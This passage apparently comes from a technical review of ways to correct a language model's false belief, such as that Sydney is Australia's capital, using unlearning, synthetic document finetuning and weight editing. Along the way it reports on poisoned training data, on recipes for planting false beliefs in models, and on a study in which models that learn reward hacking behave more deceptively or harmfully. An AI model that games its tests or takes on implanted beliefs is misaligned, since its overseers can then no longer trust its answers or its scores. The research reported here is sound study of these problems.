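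In one example, a model incorrectly identified the gyrfalcon, an Arctic bird, as having the best camouflage in the Sahara. The search produced the belief that gyrfalcons are common in the Middle East and blend into the desert sand. UnTrac-Inv instead returned the true statement that deserts contain very little food, which doesn't explain the error.

The unlearning step then maximizes

average loss on the false beliefs and wrong answers − 0.5 · average loss on the true beliefs and right answers

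This is gradient ascent with a second term that teaches the right answer, so it closes the gap that the earlier objectives leave.

The team tested three models with about 7 billion weights on three question-answering datasets. On the questions used for training, the models corrected 87 to 94% of their earlier errors but got 4 to 11% of their earlier right answers wrong. Most answers had been right, so even these small percentages mean many new errors. For OLMo on HotpotQA, the percentages work out to about 4,200 corrected errors and 2,500 new ones.

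New questions are a better test, and the table gives OLMo's accuracy on them. The methods in the second and third rows use the same objective, but the second suppresses and strengthens only the answers, and the third does this to training texts.

| What the training targets | HotpotQA | SciQ | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 42.9% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| Answers | 39.6% | 62.0% | 65.8% |
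| Training texts | 42.9% | 65.0% | 69.6% |
| Beliefs and answers | 46.2% | 71.4% | 75.4% |

Across all models and datasets, targeting beliefs raised accuracy on new questions by 2.0 to 4.2 points over the original model. The paper's headline gain of up to 9.6 points is relative to targeting answers, which lowered accuracy in every case. Simply penalizing the answer "Sydney" may therefore lower accuracy too.

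Between 20 and 32% of the wording of the false beliefs appeared in the pretraining data, compared with 56 to 80% for paraphrased training texts. Niwa and colleagues conclude that the models had mostly constructed these beliefs rather than memorized them. The figures fit that view, although a word search misses paraphrased sources. The method finds a sentence that makes the wrong answer likely, but the model may not have relied on it. Nobody checked whether people found the sentences plausible.

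For the direct question about Australia's capital, the answer almost repeats the belief, so the search adds little. The search could help more with the practical items on the test panel. If the model books a hotel in Sydney for a meeting at parliament, the blank might contain "Australia's parliament meets in Sydney", a second false belief that the developer hadn't listed.

### Cutting the paths back to the belief

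That second belief could also undo the repair. A model that no longer calls Sydney the capital, but still places the parliament there, can work out the old answer. Deep unlearning weakens such supporting facts along with the target. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, published a method in September 2026 that tries to do this with as few deletions as possible. It has three steps:

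1. Search: the program asks the model about the subject of the target fact, then about the people and things named in the reply, looking for chains of facts that lead to the object. A tool called the Jacobian lens adds names that the model's middle layers represent but its reply omits.
2. Select: another language model discards chains that don't support the target. Multiple-choice questions then measure the model's confidence in each remaining fact.
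3. Sever: an algorithm finds the minimum cut, which is the set of facts with the lowest total confidence that includes at least one fact from every chain. The developer unlearns this set and the target together, with NPO or a similar method.

The last step treats losing a fact as worse the more confident the model is in it. That makes sense for private or copyrighted facts, which are usually true, but it can go wrong for a false belief. Suppose the Sydney model has two supporting chains, with these illustrative confidences.

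| Chain | Fact | True? | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Australia's legislature is the federal parliament | Yes | 0.8 |
| 1 | The federal parliament meets in Sydney | No | 0.5 |
| 2 | Australia's highest court is the High Court | Yes | 0.5 |
| 2 | The High Court has its seat in Sydney | No | 0.7 |

The minimum cut has a total weight of 1.0, but it deletes the true fact about the High Court along with the false claim about the parliament. Deleting the two false claims has a total weight of 1.2, so the developer should give true facts a much higher weight. A valid argument for a falsehood must contain at least one false premise, which the developer can delete. If the model reached "Sydney" by a bad inference from true facts, there is no false premise to delete, and cutting would only destroy knowledge.

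Wang and colleagues tested the method on facts from the Harry Potter novels, with 100 target facts per model. A path score of 0 means the supporting chains are as strong as before, and 1 means all are broken. The table gives the results for NPO without a retain term.

| Facts unlearned | Qwen3.5-27B: path score | Qwen: nearby answers unchanged | Gemma4-31B: path score | Gemma: nearby answers unchanged | Gemma: reasoning accuracy |
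|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% | 81% |
| Targets only | 0.79 | 89% | 0.57 | 90% | 75% |
| Targets and all supporting facts | 0.97 | 65% | 1.00 | 0% | 0% |
| Targets and minimum cut | 0.93 | 78% | 0.70 | 90% | 71% |

Gemma's perfect score in the third row is meaningless, because a model that fails every question also fails the ones about supporting facts. The minimum cut avoided this collapse and still broke more chains than unlearning the targets alone. But on Qwen, the minimum cut changed more than a fifth of the answers about nearby facts, so damage to neighbouring topics, which the RippleBench benchmark measures, remains a concern.

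The path score comes from questions about one supporting fact at a time, so it doesn't test whether the model can still combine them. The method also got weaker with more targets. The average score on Qwen fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200. A developer with one false belief is at the easy end of that range, provided that the search finds the important chains.

Further training can often restore unlearned knowledge. Triantafillou and colleagues point to a separate literature on whether unlearning methods delete knowledge or only suppress it.

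### Entangled facts

Facts with many connections may behave differently from isolated ones. Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, measured this for Harry Potter and for US senators. They linked people and things that appear together in the source texts, then gave each prompt an entanglement score:

score = Σ (number of times the prompt names n) · 0.85^(links from n to the nearest central figure)

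A prompt therefore scores high if it names many people or things close to the center of the network. The team tested two unlearning methods on four models with 2.7 to 13 billion weights. The first method trains the model to continue prompts about the topic with generic text. The second combines gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's other outputs.

Entanglement predicts leakage, but the direction depends on the unlearning method. Before unlearning, models recalled facts more often when the prompt had a high entanglement score, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. After training on generic text, the correlations were weaker but still positive (0.16 to 0.33), so entangled facts leaked most. After gradient ascent, they were negative (−0.14 to −0.25), so entangled facts leaked least.

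To test for a causal effect, Shah and colleagues reworded prompts to change their scores without changing the question, for example by replacing a pronoun with a name.

| Change to the prompt | Recall after generic-text training | Recall after gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|
| Low score raised | 11% → 69% | 13% → 4% |
| High score lowered | 74% → 12% | 37% → 62% |

They take the reversal as evidence that gradient ascent disrupts the stored knowledge. A simpler possible explanation is that an extra name gives the model a hint, but after gradient ascent it may also trigger the suppression the model learned for that name. Prompts in which the user claimed authority don't fit the pattern. They had the highest average scores, yet after gradient ascent they recovered more facts than plain questions for every model and topic, by 5 to 17 percentage points.

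Sydney and Australia are presumably about as well connected as any city and country. After unlearning, the developer should therefore test the model with both bare questions about the capital and questions full of related names, since either kind could bring the belief back. The developer should also check for invented answers, which became more likely for entangled prompts after gradient ascent.

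### When only some of the bad data is known

All these methods need examples, and a search for false posts will rarely find every one. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) studied how much of the bad data a developer has to identify in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*. They corrupted the training data of image classifiers in two ways. In the poisoning test, they added a small white patch to some images and gave them all the same class label, so that the classifier learned to link the patch to that class. In the confusion test, they swapped the labels of half the images in two classes, such as cats and dogs.

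Retraining without the identified images would be the perfect solution for privacy. Against poisoning, it had no effect when the team had identified less than 80% of the bad images. The bad images made up only 1% of the data, but those left in were enough to teach the model the link again. In the confusion test, retraining helped more with each increase in the share of bad images identified.

One method, Selective Synaptic Dampening, shrinks the weights that matter far more for the known bad images than for the rest of the data. It removed the poison when the team had identified only 10% of it. But it lowered accuracy on other images by 9 points in one dataset and 3 in another, and it did not fix the confused classes. Goel and colleagues found that a few weights stood out for the poison, whereas the confusion was spread over many.

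Later methods reduce some of these problems. *Potion* (Schoepf, 2024) lowered the average accuracy loss for poisoning from 5.68% to 1.41%. *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues, 2025) showed that success depends on how similar the bad examples are to each other and how many of them the developer knows about. REM adds neurons to the network, steers the effect of undiscovered bad data into those neurons during further training, then switches them off. It worked for both random and systematic errors, with 10 to 100% of the bad data known. *Subtract the Corruption* (2025) does not need the original training data. It uses a small set of corrupted examples to estimate the direction in which the corruption moved the weights, then moves the weights back.

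The false posts about Sydney all make the same claim, so they are probably more like the poison than like random errors. If so, retraining without the known posts may fail, while a method that targets what the posts have in common could work from a small sample. This is a guess based on image classifiers, and *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) still describes existing methods as degrading rapidly when the developer knows less than 80% of the bad data.

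*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) reports encouraging results for language models on summarization. Across nine models and six datasets, an influence-based search identified poisoned fine-tuning examples with 92.6% precision, and gradient ascent on those examples restored 85.3% of the original behavior. Precision is the share of flagged examples that were poisoned, so it doesn't measure how many poisoned examples the search missed. The poison changed how the models wrote summaries, such as how much they copied from the source, which is a broader target than one fact.

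Removing the effect of the bad data may not bring back the right answer. Schoepf and colleagues cite work by Rezaei and others showing that standard unlearning methods for language models can fail to restore what a model knew before the corruption. If the Sydney model never learned much about Canberra, there is nothing to restore, so the developer has to teach it the right answer.

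## Correcting the belief by further training

Developers can use several kinds of further training to teach a model the right answer. Clean training uses ordinary text without the false statements, in the hope that the belief fades. Truthful correction uses short statements of the right answer, such as "The capital of Australia is Canberra". Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) uses thousands of varied documents, written by another language model, that all treat the right answer as true. None of these methods requires knowing where the belief came from.

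### Planted capitals and clean training

Tian and Rizoiu compared clean training with truthful correction. They first trained models on short false sentences such as "The capital of France is Berlin", and trained control models on the same sentences with the true capitals. After 1,000 false statements per country, eight models with 0.5 to 48 billion weights preferred the false capital in 96 to 100% of direct comparisons.

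The models then played the card game mentioned earlier, Guess the Capital. Each game has eight city cards, including the true capital and the planted one. The model answers seven yes-or-no questions, such as "Is the capital of France one of these four cities?", and a fixed rule picks the card that best fits the answers. Any two cards differ on exactly four questions, so a single wrong answer can't change the result. The planted card can usually beat the true one only if at least three of the answers to the four questions that separate them follow the falsehood.

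The planted belief affected the game much less than the direct answers. The planted card won only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than in the control models. The smallest model preferred the planted capital in every direct comparison, but it sided with the falsehood on only 42.4% of the yes-or-no questions that separated the two cities. If its answers were independent, the probability of at least three out of four going that way would be

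4 · 0.424³ · 0.576 + 0.424⁴ ≈ 0.21

The planted card in fact won 21.3% of the games.

A model could also answer the direct question correctly despite damage to the true belief. After 500 false statements per country, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. Yet those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the planted card replaced the right one. In the same cases, the true capital's lead in log-probability had shrunk from 18.4 to 0.15 per token. A developer should therefore record which of "Canberra" and "Sydney" the model prefers and by how much.

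Further training on clean text did not remove the planted capitals. In one study, models with 1.5 billion weights received 2,048 more updates on geography statements about other countries. Afterwards they began their answers with the planted city on 146 of 165 prompts, up from 121, and the count rose in all three runs. The clean statements may have made the models more likely to complete short geography sentences, and so to name the planted city. Training on new background text didn't help either. A Llama model still asserted the planted capital in 11 of 12 sentences, and a Gemma model did so in all 12. Text that never mentions a country's capital produces little gradient on that answer.

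Further training can remove one detail of a false belief and leave the rest. The misleading bushfire posts said that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, police had charged 24 people over deliberately lit fires and taken some form of legal action against 183. As training went on, models trained on the posts gave the figure 183 less often, falling from 22 to 3 of 48 replies. But many switched to 133, so decisions that depended on whether the number was above 50 or 100 were wrong in 86 of 96 cases, up from 78. Errors also rose in models trained only on neutral text, so the posts explain only part of the problem.

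The team then varied the number and the wording separately. Passages that said "arrests for arson" led models to claim such arrests in 58% of answers, even when the passages gave the correct number, 24. Passages about charges never led models to make that claim, even when they gave the wrong number. For the Sydney belief, this suggests that training should also correct related claims, such as where parliament meets.

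### Teaching the true statement

Truthful correction worked on direct questions. It also lasted in the Llama and Gemma models. After training on 512,000 more tokens that didn't mention the target countries, neither model gave a planted capital on any of 48 factual tests. The effect on decisions was less clear. The table shows two studies on models with 1.5 billion weights, where picking a card at random would be right 12.5% of the time.

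| How the false statements entered the data | True capital preferred after correction | Right card before correction | Right card after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| In place of the true ones | 96–100% | 81–94% | 10.8% |
| Beside the true ones | 98.8% | 88.8% | 82.7% |

The 10.8% arose because the models had stopped answering the yes-or-no questions meaningfully. They answered "true" to 50.1% of the questions where that was correct and to 49.0% of the others. The old belief had not returned, since the planted card won only 25 of 825 games. Control models that had never learned the false capitals still picked the right card 88.4% of the time after the same correction.

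Tian and Rizoiu conclude that correction restores the fact but not the decisions built on it. However, their figures suggest that the correction itself broke many of those decisions, since the models had made most of them correctly beforehand, despite giving false direct answers. The cause is unknown, but the narrow format of the training statements may have contributed, as both the false and the true ones used the same few short templates. In Llama and Gemma, models with no planted falsehood also lost their ability to make decisions after correction.

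The second row is closer to the Sydney model, which has presumably seen many true pages about Canberra. Most decisions in that row survived, and some control models also did poorly, so the small loss may be unrelated to the falsehood. But the corrected models still showed traces of it. The true capital's median lead in log-probability was 4.5 to 5.1, compared with 12.9 to 16.8 in control models after the same correction. A developer who relies on short true statements could therefore get the right answer by a much smaller margin than for an ordinary fact.

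### How synthetic document finetuning works

SDF avoids the narrow format. Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, described the procedure that Slocum and colleagues later built on. (They are not the Wang and colleagues who cut the chains of supporting facts.) Applied to the Sydney belief, it would run as follows:

1. Write a "universe context", a description several paragraphs long of a world in which the chosen statement is true. Here it can simply be an accurate account of Canberra, the parliament and Sydney.
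2. Summarize it as a list of key facts.
3. For each key fact, have a language model list types of document that might mention it, such as news reports, textbooks and travel guides.
4. Have the model turn each type into specific ideas, and write several documents for each idea.
5. Have it revise every document to remove contradictions with the universe context.
6. Train the target model to predict the documents token by token, as in pretraining.

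Wang and colleagues at first credited the revision step with a large improvement. They later found that, because of a bug, the model writing the documents had not been given the universe context, so revision was correcting avoidable mistakes. After they fixed the bug, revision helped only modestly.

A newer version in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* varies the documents by combining eighteen document types, six styles, three lengths from 110 to 520 words, and four ways of treating the fact: stating it, assuming it, mentioning it in passing and elaborating on it. A final edit removes hedges, placeholders and any allusion to the competing fact.

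Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, which cost roughly $80 per fact to generate. The belief usually appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. Consistency and clear statements of the fact helped a great deal, while the documents' realism and the apparent credibility of their sources made little difference. Variety hardly affected answers to direct questions, but it greatly improved the model's use of the fact in indirect ones. This is a reason to expect better decisions from SDF than from repeated short statements, although nobody has compared the two on Guess the Capital.

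SDF can also make a model bring up the fact where it doesn't belong. After training on false claims about the ALS drug Relyvrio, one model worked the drug into advice for a novelist. To reduce this, Slocum and colleagues mixed in an equal number of ordinary web documents. They also put a short marker at the start of each synthetic document and left it out of the loss. The model still learns the fact, but it learns to raise the subject mainly after the marker, which users never type. Using fewer documents is another option, though *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that this, like adding more ordinary text, also affected the strength of the belief.

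### Prompting, editing and SDF compared

*Believe It or Not* compared SDF with prompting and weight editing on the 24 false facts described earlier. For prompting, Slocum and colleagues had Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts per fact and used the most effective one. For editing, they split each universe context into single claims and applied AlphaEdit to them.

Prompting and SDF both led the model to use the facts in related tasks, but AlphaEdit mostly failed. It often planted one consequence of a fact without the others, and more edits per claim did not reliably help. Prompting and SDF differed when the team told the model that it had just trained on something false and should answer from first principles. Belief then fell sharply in the prompted model but only slightly after SDF. The results also held when the team asked the questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although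 the documents were all in English.

SDF was weakest on the least plausible facts. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but recognized it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. The probability that the original model gave the false answer predicted SDF's success well, explaining about 60% of the variation on most tests.

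The comparison is somewhat unfair to editing. AlphaEdit suits short, single facts, and it might do better on a simple one such as a country's capital, but the universe contexts were long stories with complicated claims. SDF also used far more computation, and the team had developed the SDF procedure on the same Llama model used for most of the tests. Still, the results favour SDF when a model has to use the corrected fact in its reasoning.

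### Does this carry over to a true fact?

These experiments mainly replaced true beliefs with false ones, while the developer of the Sydney model wants the opposite. Slocum and colleagues did implant 20 true facts, but only for use in their adversarial probe. Wang and colleagues found that synthetic documents taught models about recent true events at least as well as real documents did. However, the models had no prior knowledge of those events, so the training did not have to overcome a firm false belief.

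Restoring a true fact should be easier in some ways than planting a false one, which has to compete with related facts the model has learned. The Sydney model already gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.35, and much of what it has learned about Australia's parliament and embassies probably fits Canberra too.

Jose and Stastny (2026) report a more worrying result in *Shallow Beliefs*. Models that learn reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the tests that score their work, can become harmful or deceptive in other situations too. To try to break this link, the team trained a Llama model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. The model seemed to accept the idea, defending it in debate and applying it in related tasks. But after learning to hack, it scored higher for misaligned behavior (0.37 to 0.55) than models that weren't trained on the documents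 (0.25 to 0.36).

In another experiment, Jose and Stastny used SDF to link reward hacking to particular ethical views, and models that learned to hack then adopted those views. They conclude that SDF can form new associations predictably but struggles to override existing ones. This is only indirect evidence here, because a link between a behavior and a set of values is very different from the name of a capital. But it suggests that a model could pass the whole test panel after SDF and still associate Sydney with "capital". Later training might strengthen that association again, so the developer should repeat the panel after every later training stage.

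### Documents that deny a claim can teach it

If a corrective document quotes the falsehood and warns against it, the warning may have little effect in training. Slocum and colleagues found that disclaimers at the top of their synthetic documents reduced belief in the most implausible claims but made little or no difference for the others.

In May 2026, researchers reported a larger test of this effect, which they called negation neglect. They invented six false claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. For each claim, they trained a separate copy of a Qwen model with 397 billion weights, then asked it 50 questions.

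| Documents | Average belief in the claim |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 2.5% |
| State the claim as true | 92.4% |
| Same, with warnings before and after that the claim is false | 88.6% |
| Warnings plus the true version of events | 39.9% |
| Denial within the sentence (two claims only) | 0% and 7% |

Repeating the warning before and after every sentence about the claim hardly helped, and neither did labelling the claims as fiction or giving them a 3% chance of being true. Belief was only 15.3% when the warned documents were in the model's prompt, so the model could understand the warnings, and the problem arose when it trained on them.

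One possible reason is that most tokens in such a document belong to the false story, and minimizing the loss makes those tokens more probable regardless of the warning. In "Ed Sheeran did not win", by contrast, the denial is part of the sentence the model learns to predict.

The researchers also checked whether a model could learn the documents without believing them. They added 150 questions with answers that denied the claim, and the model learned to predict the documents equally well while rejecting the claim. When they removed those questions and continued training, the belief quickly came back. They infer that training favours solutions in which the claim is true, but do not know why.

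Even a denial within the same sentence does not fully stop the model from learning the claim. The 7% came from documents saying that Brennan Holloway, an invented man, was not a dentist. The model denied that he was a dentist when asked open questions, but still filled gaps in sentences with "dentist". When the researchers left words about dentistry out of the loss, the figure fell to 1.6%.

A debunking page may therefore be a source of the false belief. A page headed "Sydney is the capital of Australia" with the verdict "False" underneath resembles the documents with warnings. A developer who sorts search results into pages that assert the claim and pages that deny it should treat both groups as possible sources, and test the denials separately by removing them and retraining.

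It is still unclear whether this happens in ordinary pretraining, where debunking pages are mixed with many accurate ones. Models generally know that Harry Potter is fictional. In rough early tests, the researchers found that some models repeated the conclusions of retracted papers, yet knew about the retraction when asked about the paper itself. But those models may also have trained on copies without the retraction notice.

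### Rules for corrective documents

The experiments above lead to six rules for writing the documents:

1. State the truth and leave out the falsehood. If a denial is necessary, put it in the same clause, as in "Sydney is not the capital", and use it rarely.
2. Treat the truth as ordinary. Phrases such as "surprisingly" and "contrary to popular belief" mark it as unusual. Slocum and colleagues found that their documents contained many such words, and that models asked about their surprising beliefs often named the implanted fact.
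3. Vary the type, style and length of the documents, and have many of them use the fact without announcing it.
4. Correct the whole story. The documents should also place the parliament, the High Court and the embassies in Canberra, and describe Sydney as the largest city.
5. Put the names in both orders, so that the documents also help with reversed questions.
6. Check every detail. A language model may invent experts or studies to support its point, and these would become new falsehoods.

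Invented details may also harm the model more broadly. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, models trained by SDF on a single false fact became worse at telling real things from invented ones, although their scores on general knowledge and mathematics tests hardly changed. Accurate documents might avoid this problem, but the experiment didn't include them.

A bad corrective document for the Sydney belief would be:

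> WARNING: the following claim is false. "Sydney is the capital of Australia. The federal parliament meets near the harbour, and most foreign embassies are within walking distance." None of this is true.

It spends most of its words on the false story, adds two more false claims and never mentions Canberra. A better document would be:

> The delegation will spend three days in Australia's capital, Canberra. Tuesday's meetings are at Parliament House, and the embassy is a short taxi ride away. The drive from the Sydney office takes about three hours. On Thursday the group will visit the High Court, also in Canberra, before flying home.

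This itinerary states the fact once and then relies on it. Other documents in the set should state it more directly, as an encyclopedia would, or use it in passing. None should copy questions from the test panel.

Because the Sydney model already assigns "Canberra" a fairly high probability, the developer can start with about 2,000 documents and an equal amount of ordinary text, run the panel, and add more documents only if the model's answers to the indirect questions still favour Sydney. The developer can also train a second copy of the model on the same amount of ordinary text alone to measure how much damage comes from further training in general, which can be large. In one of Tian and Rizoiu's experiments, a model lost 4.4 points on the MMLU knowledge test after training on false capitals, and 4.1 points when the capitals were true.

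## Checking related facts and practical decisions

A repaired model may name Canberra whenever someone asks for Australia's capital and still tell a visitor to go to Sydney to watch a parliamentary debate. Tian and Rizoiu's corrected models similarly gave right answers but made bad decisions. To find errors like these, the developer first has to decide which other answers the repair should change.

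| Statement | After the repair | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The federal parliament meets in Canberra | Must change, if the model had put it in Sydney | The error belongs to the same false story |
| Sydney is Australia's largest city | Must stay | It is true and doesn't depend on the capital |
| The Reserve Bank has its head office in Sydney | Must stay | It is true, although many national institutions are in Canberra |
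| The prime minister lives in Canberra | Arguable | There are official residences in both cities |

The Reserve Bank row tests for overcorrection. After training on many documents about institutions in Canberra, a model might start placing every institution there.

### Six kinds of related fact

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) sorted the effects of an edit on related facts into six kinds and built a benchmark, RippleEdits, to test them in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. In their notation, an edit changes (e, r, o) to (e, r, o\*). Here e is Australia, r is "has the capital", o is Sydney and o\* is Canberra.

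| Criterion | What it covers | Question for the Sydney model | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Facts that follow from the logic of the relation | Of which country is Canberra the capital? | Australia |
| Compositionality I | The edited fact plus a fact about the new object | Which lake lies in the middle of Australia's capital? | Lake Burley Griffin |
| Compositionality II | Another subject that leads to the edited one | What is the capital of the country where Uluru is? | Canberra |
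| Subject aliasing | Other names for the subject | What is the capital of the Commonwealth of Australia? | Canberra |
| Preservation | Other right answers, where a relation allows several | Which city besides Canberra has been Australia's seat of government? | Melbourne |
| Relation specificity | Facts about the subject that don't depend on the edit | What is Australia's largest city? | Sydney |

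The criteria reach only two steps from the subject or object of the edit. They would probably miss the Reserve Bank.

The benchmark has 2,000 edits that add recent facts, 1,000 that change random facts and 1,000 that change facts about popular subjects. The last two groups replace true facts with false ones, such as that London is the capital of France. Each edit comes with about 19 to 27 test questions on average. Cohen and colleagues applied ROME, MEMIT and MEND to models with 1.5 to 20 billion weights. They scored only edits that had worked, and only questions that the model could answer before the edit.

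Even so, average accuracy was only 38 to 66%. Accuracy was at least 86.8% in every setting when the test used another name for the subject, but it varied widely on the other criteria. The table gives the results for GPT-2 XL, averaged over the three groups of edits.

| Method | Logical generalization | Compositionality I | Compositionality II | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 39.1% | 17.0% | 13.6% | 34.4% |
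| ROME | 26.5% | 37.9% | 37.7% | 37.6% |
| MEMIT | 29.0% | 35.3% | 39.1% | 39.1% |

With ROME on GPT-J, accuracy on logical generalization was 53.8% for random facts but 5.5% for facts about popular subjects. Cohen and colleagues suggest that popular subjects have more connected facts to update, so a false belief about Australia may be harder to correct in this respect.

They also read 200 failures for each of several combinations of model and method. After ROME edits, the model gave the old answer in only 20.5 to 27% of the failures. In the rest, it declined to answer, gave a new wrong answer or produced unrelated text. A developer who checks only whether "Sydney" has disappeared would therefore miss most of the failures.

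On a 7-billion-weight LLaMA model, putting the new fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that" scored 29 points higher than editing the weights with ROME. This suggests that the models could often work out the consequences of a fact when it was in the prompt, and that editing the weights did not make the fact available in the same way.

### Questions that take several steps

Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MQuAKE*, tested whether edits carry through longer chains of facts. If an edit changes the British prime minister from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak, the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" should change too. They collected chains of two to four facts that GPT-J could recall individually, changed up to four of the facts, and asked questions about the end of each chain.

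| Method, on GPT-J | Edited facts recalled | Every fact in the chain recalled | Question answered directly | Question answered with written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 100% | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 46.9% | 26.5% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| MEND | 73.2% | 60.4% | 8.0% | 11.7% |
| ROME | 88.3% | 84.6% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| MEMIT | 96.2% | 91.3% | 7.0% | 11.8% |

The scoring in the last two columns is lenient, because a question counted as right if the model answered any one of three wordings correctly. After MEMIT edits, the model had all the necessary facts for 91.3% of the questions but answered only 7.0% of them directly. These results are a reason to test questions that take several steps, but GPT-J is a small model from 2021, so they don't show how well a current model would do.

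A possible explanation is that the edited fact sits in a layer that the later steps of the calculation don't use. A model answers a two-step question by working out the intermediate name in its earlier layers and looking up the next fact in later ones. The question about the country where Uluru is doesn't contain the word "Australia", so the model has to produce a representation of Australia on the way. An edit in layer 5 (the layer numbers here are illustrative) responds to the key for Australia in that layer. If the representation forms only in layer 12, the calculation has already passed the edit, and later layers may supply "Sydney".

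"Is Australia's capital on the coast?" has the opposite requirement. The model must retrieve "Canberra" early enough for later layers to look up where the city is, so a single edit in one layer can't work for both questions.

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, tested this explanation on GPT-J with 599 two-step questions from MQuAKE. They edited different layers with ROME and prompted the model to answer without writing out its steps.

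| Edited layers | Right, with the edited fact in the first step | Right, with the edited fact in the second step | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3% | 3.9% | 16.1% |
| 10 | 22.5% | 6.7% | 14.6% |
| 15 | 14.2% | 8.9% | 11.6% |
| 20 | 3.3% | 10.0% | 6.7% |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 23.3% | 39.8% | 31.6% |

Early edits worked better for the first step and late edits for the second, which fits the timing explanation. Timing can't fully explain the results, though, because even the best single layer for the second step gave only 10.0% accuracy. Late edits also worked poorly on rephrased questions. When these questions asked about the edited fact alone, accuracy fell from 92.5% for edits in layer 5 to 31.7% in layer 20 for first-step facts, and from 79.7% to 28.1% for second-step facts.

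Writing the same fact into six layers nearly doubled the average but seriously damaged the model. In a separate test on 100 CounterFact edits, the share of similar subjects for which the true answer stayed more probable than the inserted one fell from 76.3% to 17.0%, and the model's text became highly repetitive. For the Sydney model, this would mean correcting the answer about Uluru but making answers about New Zealand worse.

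An easier way around the problem is to have the model write out its reasoning. Once it has written "Uluru is in Australia", the word "Australia" is part of its input, so the edited layer can respond to it. This may be why ROME's score in MQuAKE rose from 7.4% to 19.9% when the model wrote out its steps. Developers should test multi-step questions with and without written reasoning, since a product may use both.

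### The reversal curse

A model that has learned "The capital of Australia is Canberra" may still fail to complete "Canberra is the capital of". Researchers call this the reversal curse. A database can look up a single record from either end, but training on the first sentence directly raises only

P("Canberra" | "The capital of Australia is")

and the model calculates P("Australia" | "Canberra is the capital of") separately. Nothing in the loss forces the two to agree. Weight edits have the same weakness, as the section on editing described, and He and colleagues cite earlier work in which ROME edits also failed to carry over to synonyms.

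Despite the reversal curse, fine-tuned models can sometimes infer a fact in the opposite order from the one they were trained on. In experiments that supplied the same information through a prompt or through fine-tuning, models usually drew such inferences more flexibly from the prompt, but fine-tuned models made some of them when the facts belonged to a larger structure of knowledge. Adding written-out inferences to the fine-tuning data also helped, which supports the advice to put both orders into corrective documents.

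Correcting the belief that Sydney is the capital of Australia involves two reversed prompts that need different training. The model should now complete "Canberra is the capital of" with "Australia" and "Sydney is the capital of" with "New South Wales". Training on a thousand sentences about Canberra may not change the Sydney completion.

### Editing a whole neighbourhood at once

If a correction doesn't spread by itself, the developer can edit the related facts together with the target, but the same update can also damage facts that should stay the same. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested five existing methods on GPT-J. On average, 62.5% of the related facts that should have changed did, but 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same went from right to wrong.

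They describe two pressures behind these failures. One arises between facts that should change together. The edited layer applies one matrix W′ to all keys, so for any two facts

|v₁ − v₂| ≤ ‖W′‖ · |k₁ − k₂|

where k₁ and k₂ are the keys, v₁ and v₂ the values, and ‖W′‖ the most by which the matrix can stretch anything. If two keys are 0.1 apart and their values have to be 5 apart, W′ must stretch some direction at least 50-fold, and every other key that points partly that way will move too. The other pressure is leakage into protected facts whose keys overlap with the edited ones.

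Their method, Joint Neighborhood Optimization (JNO), first lists the facts that should change and those that should stay. It then chooses all the new values together by minimizing

Σ −log P(oᵢ\* | vᵢ) + α Σ (1 + dᵢ) · |vᵢ − W kᵢ|² + β Σ sᵢⱼ · |vᵢ − vⱼ|²

The first sum makes each changed fact produce its new answer. The second discourages large changes, especially for a fact whose key points in nearly the same direction as a protected key; dᵢ measures this alignment. The third keeps values close together where their keys are close, since sᵢⱼ grows as the distance between two keys shrinks. The constants α and β set the balance among the sums. Before changing any weights, the program checks whether the chosen values still produce the right answers. If so, it applies an AlphaEdit-style update; otherwise, it rejects the edit.

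The table gives results for a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights after 839 edits, made in batches of ten, to facts about popular subjects. RE is another score for changes that should spread, and FF is another score for facts that should stay the same.

| Method | Edited fact | Logical generalization | RE | Subject aliasing | Relation specificity | FF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 96.3% | 53.8% | 37.3% | 58.2% | 36.1% | 36.1% |
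| MEMIT | 95.2% | 58.3% | 38.9% | 61.1% | 43.5% | 37.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 99.2% | 60.5% | 43.2% | 62.6% | 55.7% | 41.4% |
| SAKE | 99.1% | 62.5% | 49.3% | 66.4% | 58.7% | 49.7% |
| JNO | 96.2% | 72.1% | 58.2% | 73.3% | 72.4% | 63.8% |

JNO lost about three points on the edited fact, mostly because it refused 3.7% of the requests, but it scored 7 to 14 points higher than SAKE, another recent editing method, on every measure of related facts. JNO still led when it had to apply every edit, so refusing hard cases doesn't explain the gain. Removing the second sum lowered relation specificity by 16.3 points, and removing the third lowered logical generalization by 10.9, so each term seems to do what it was designed to do.

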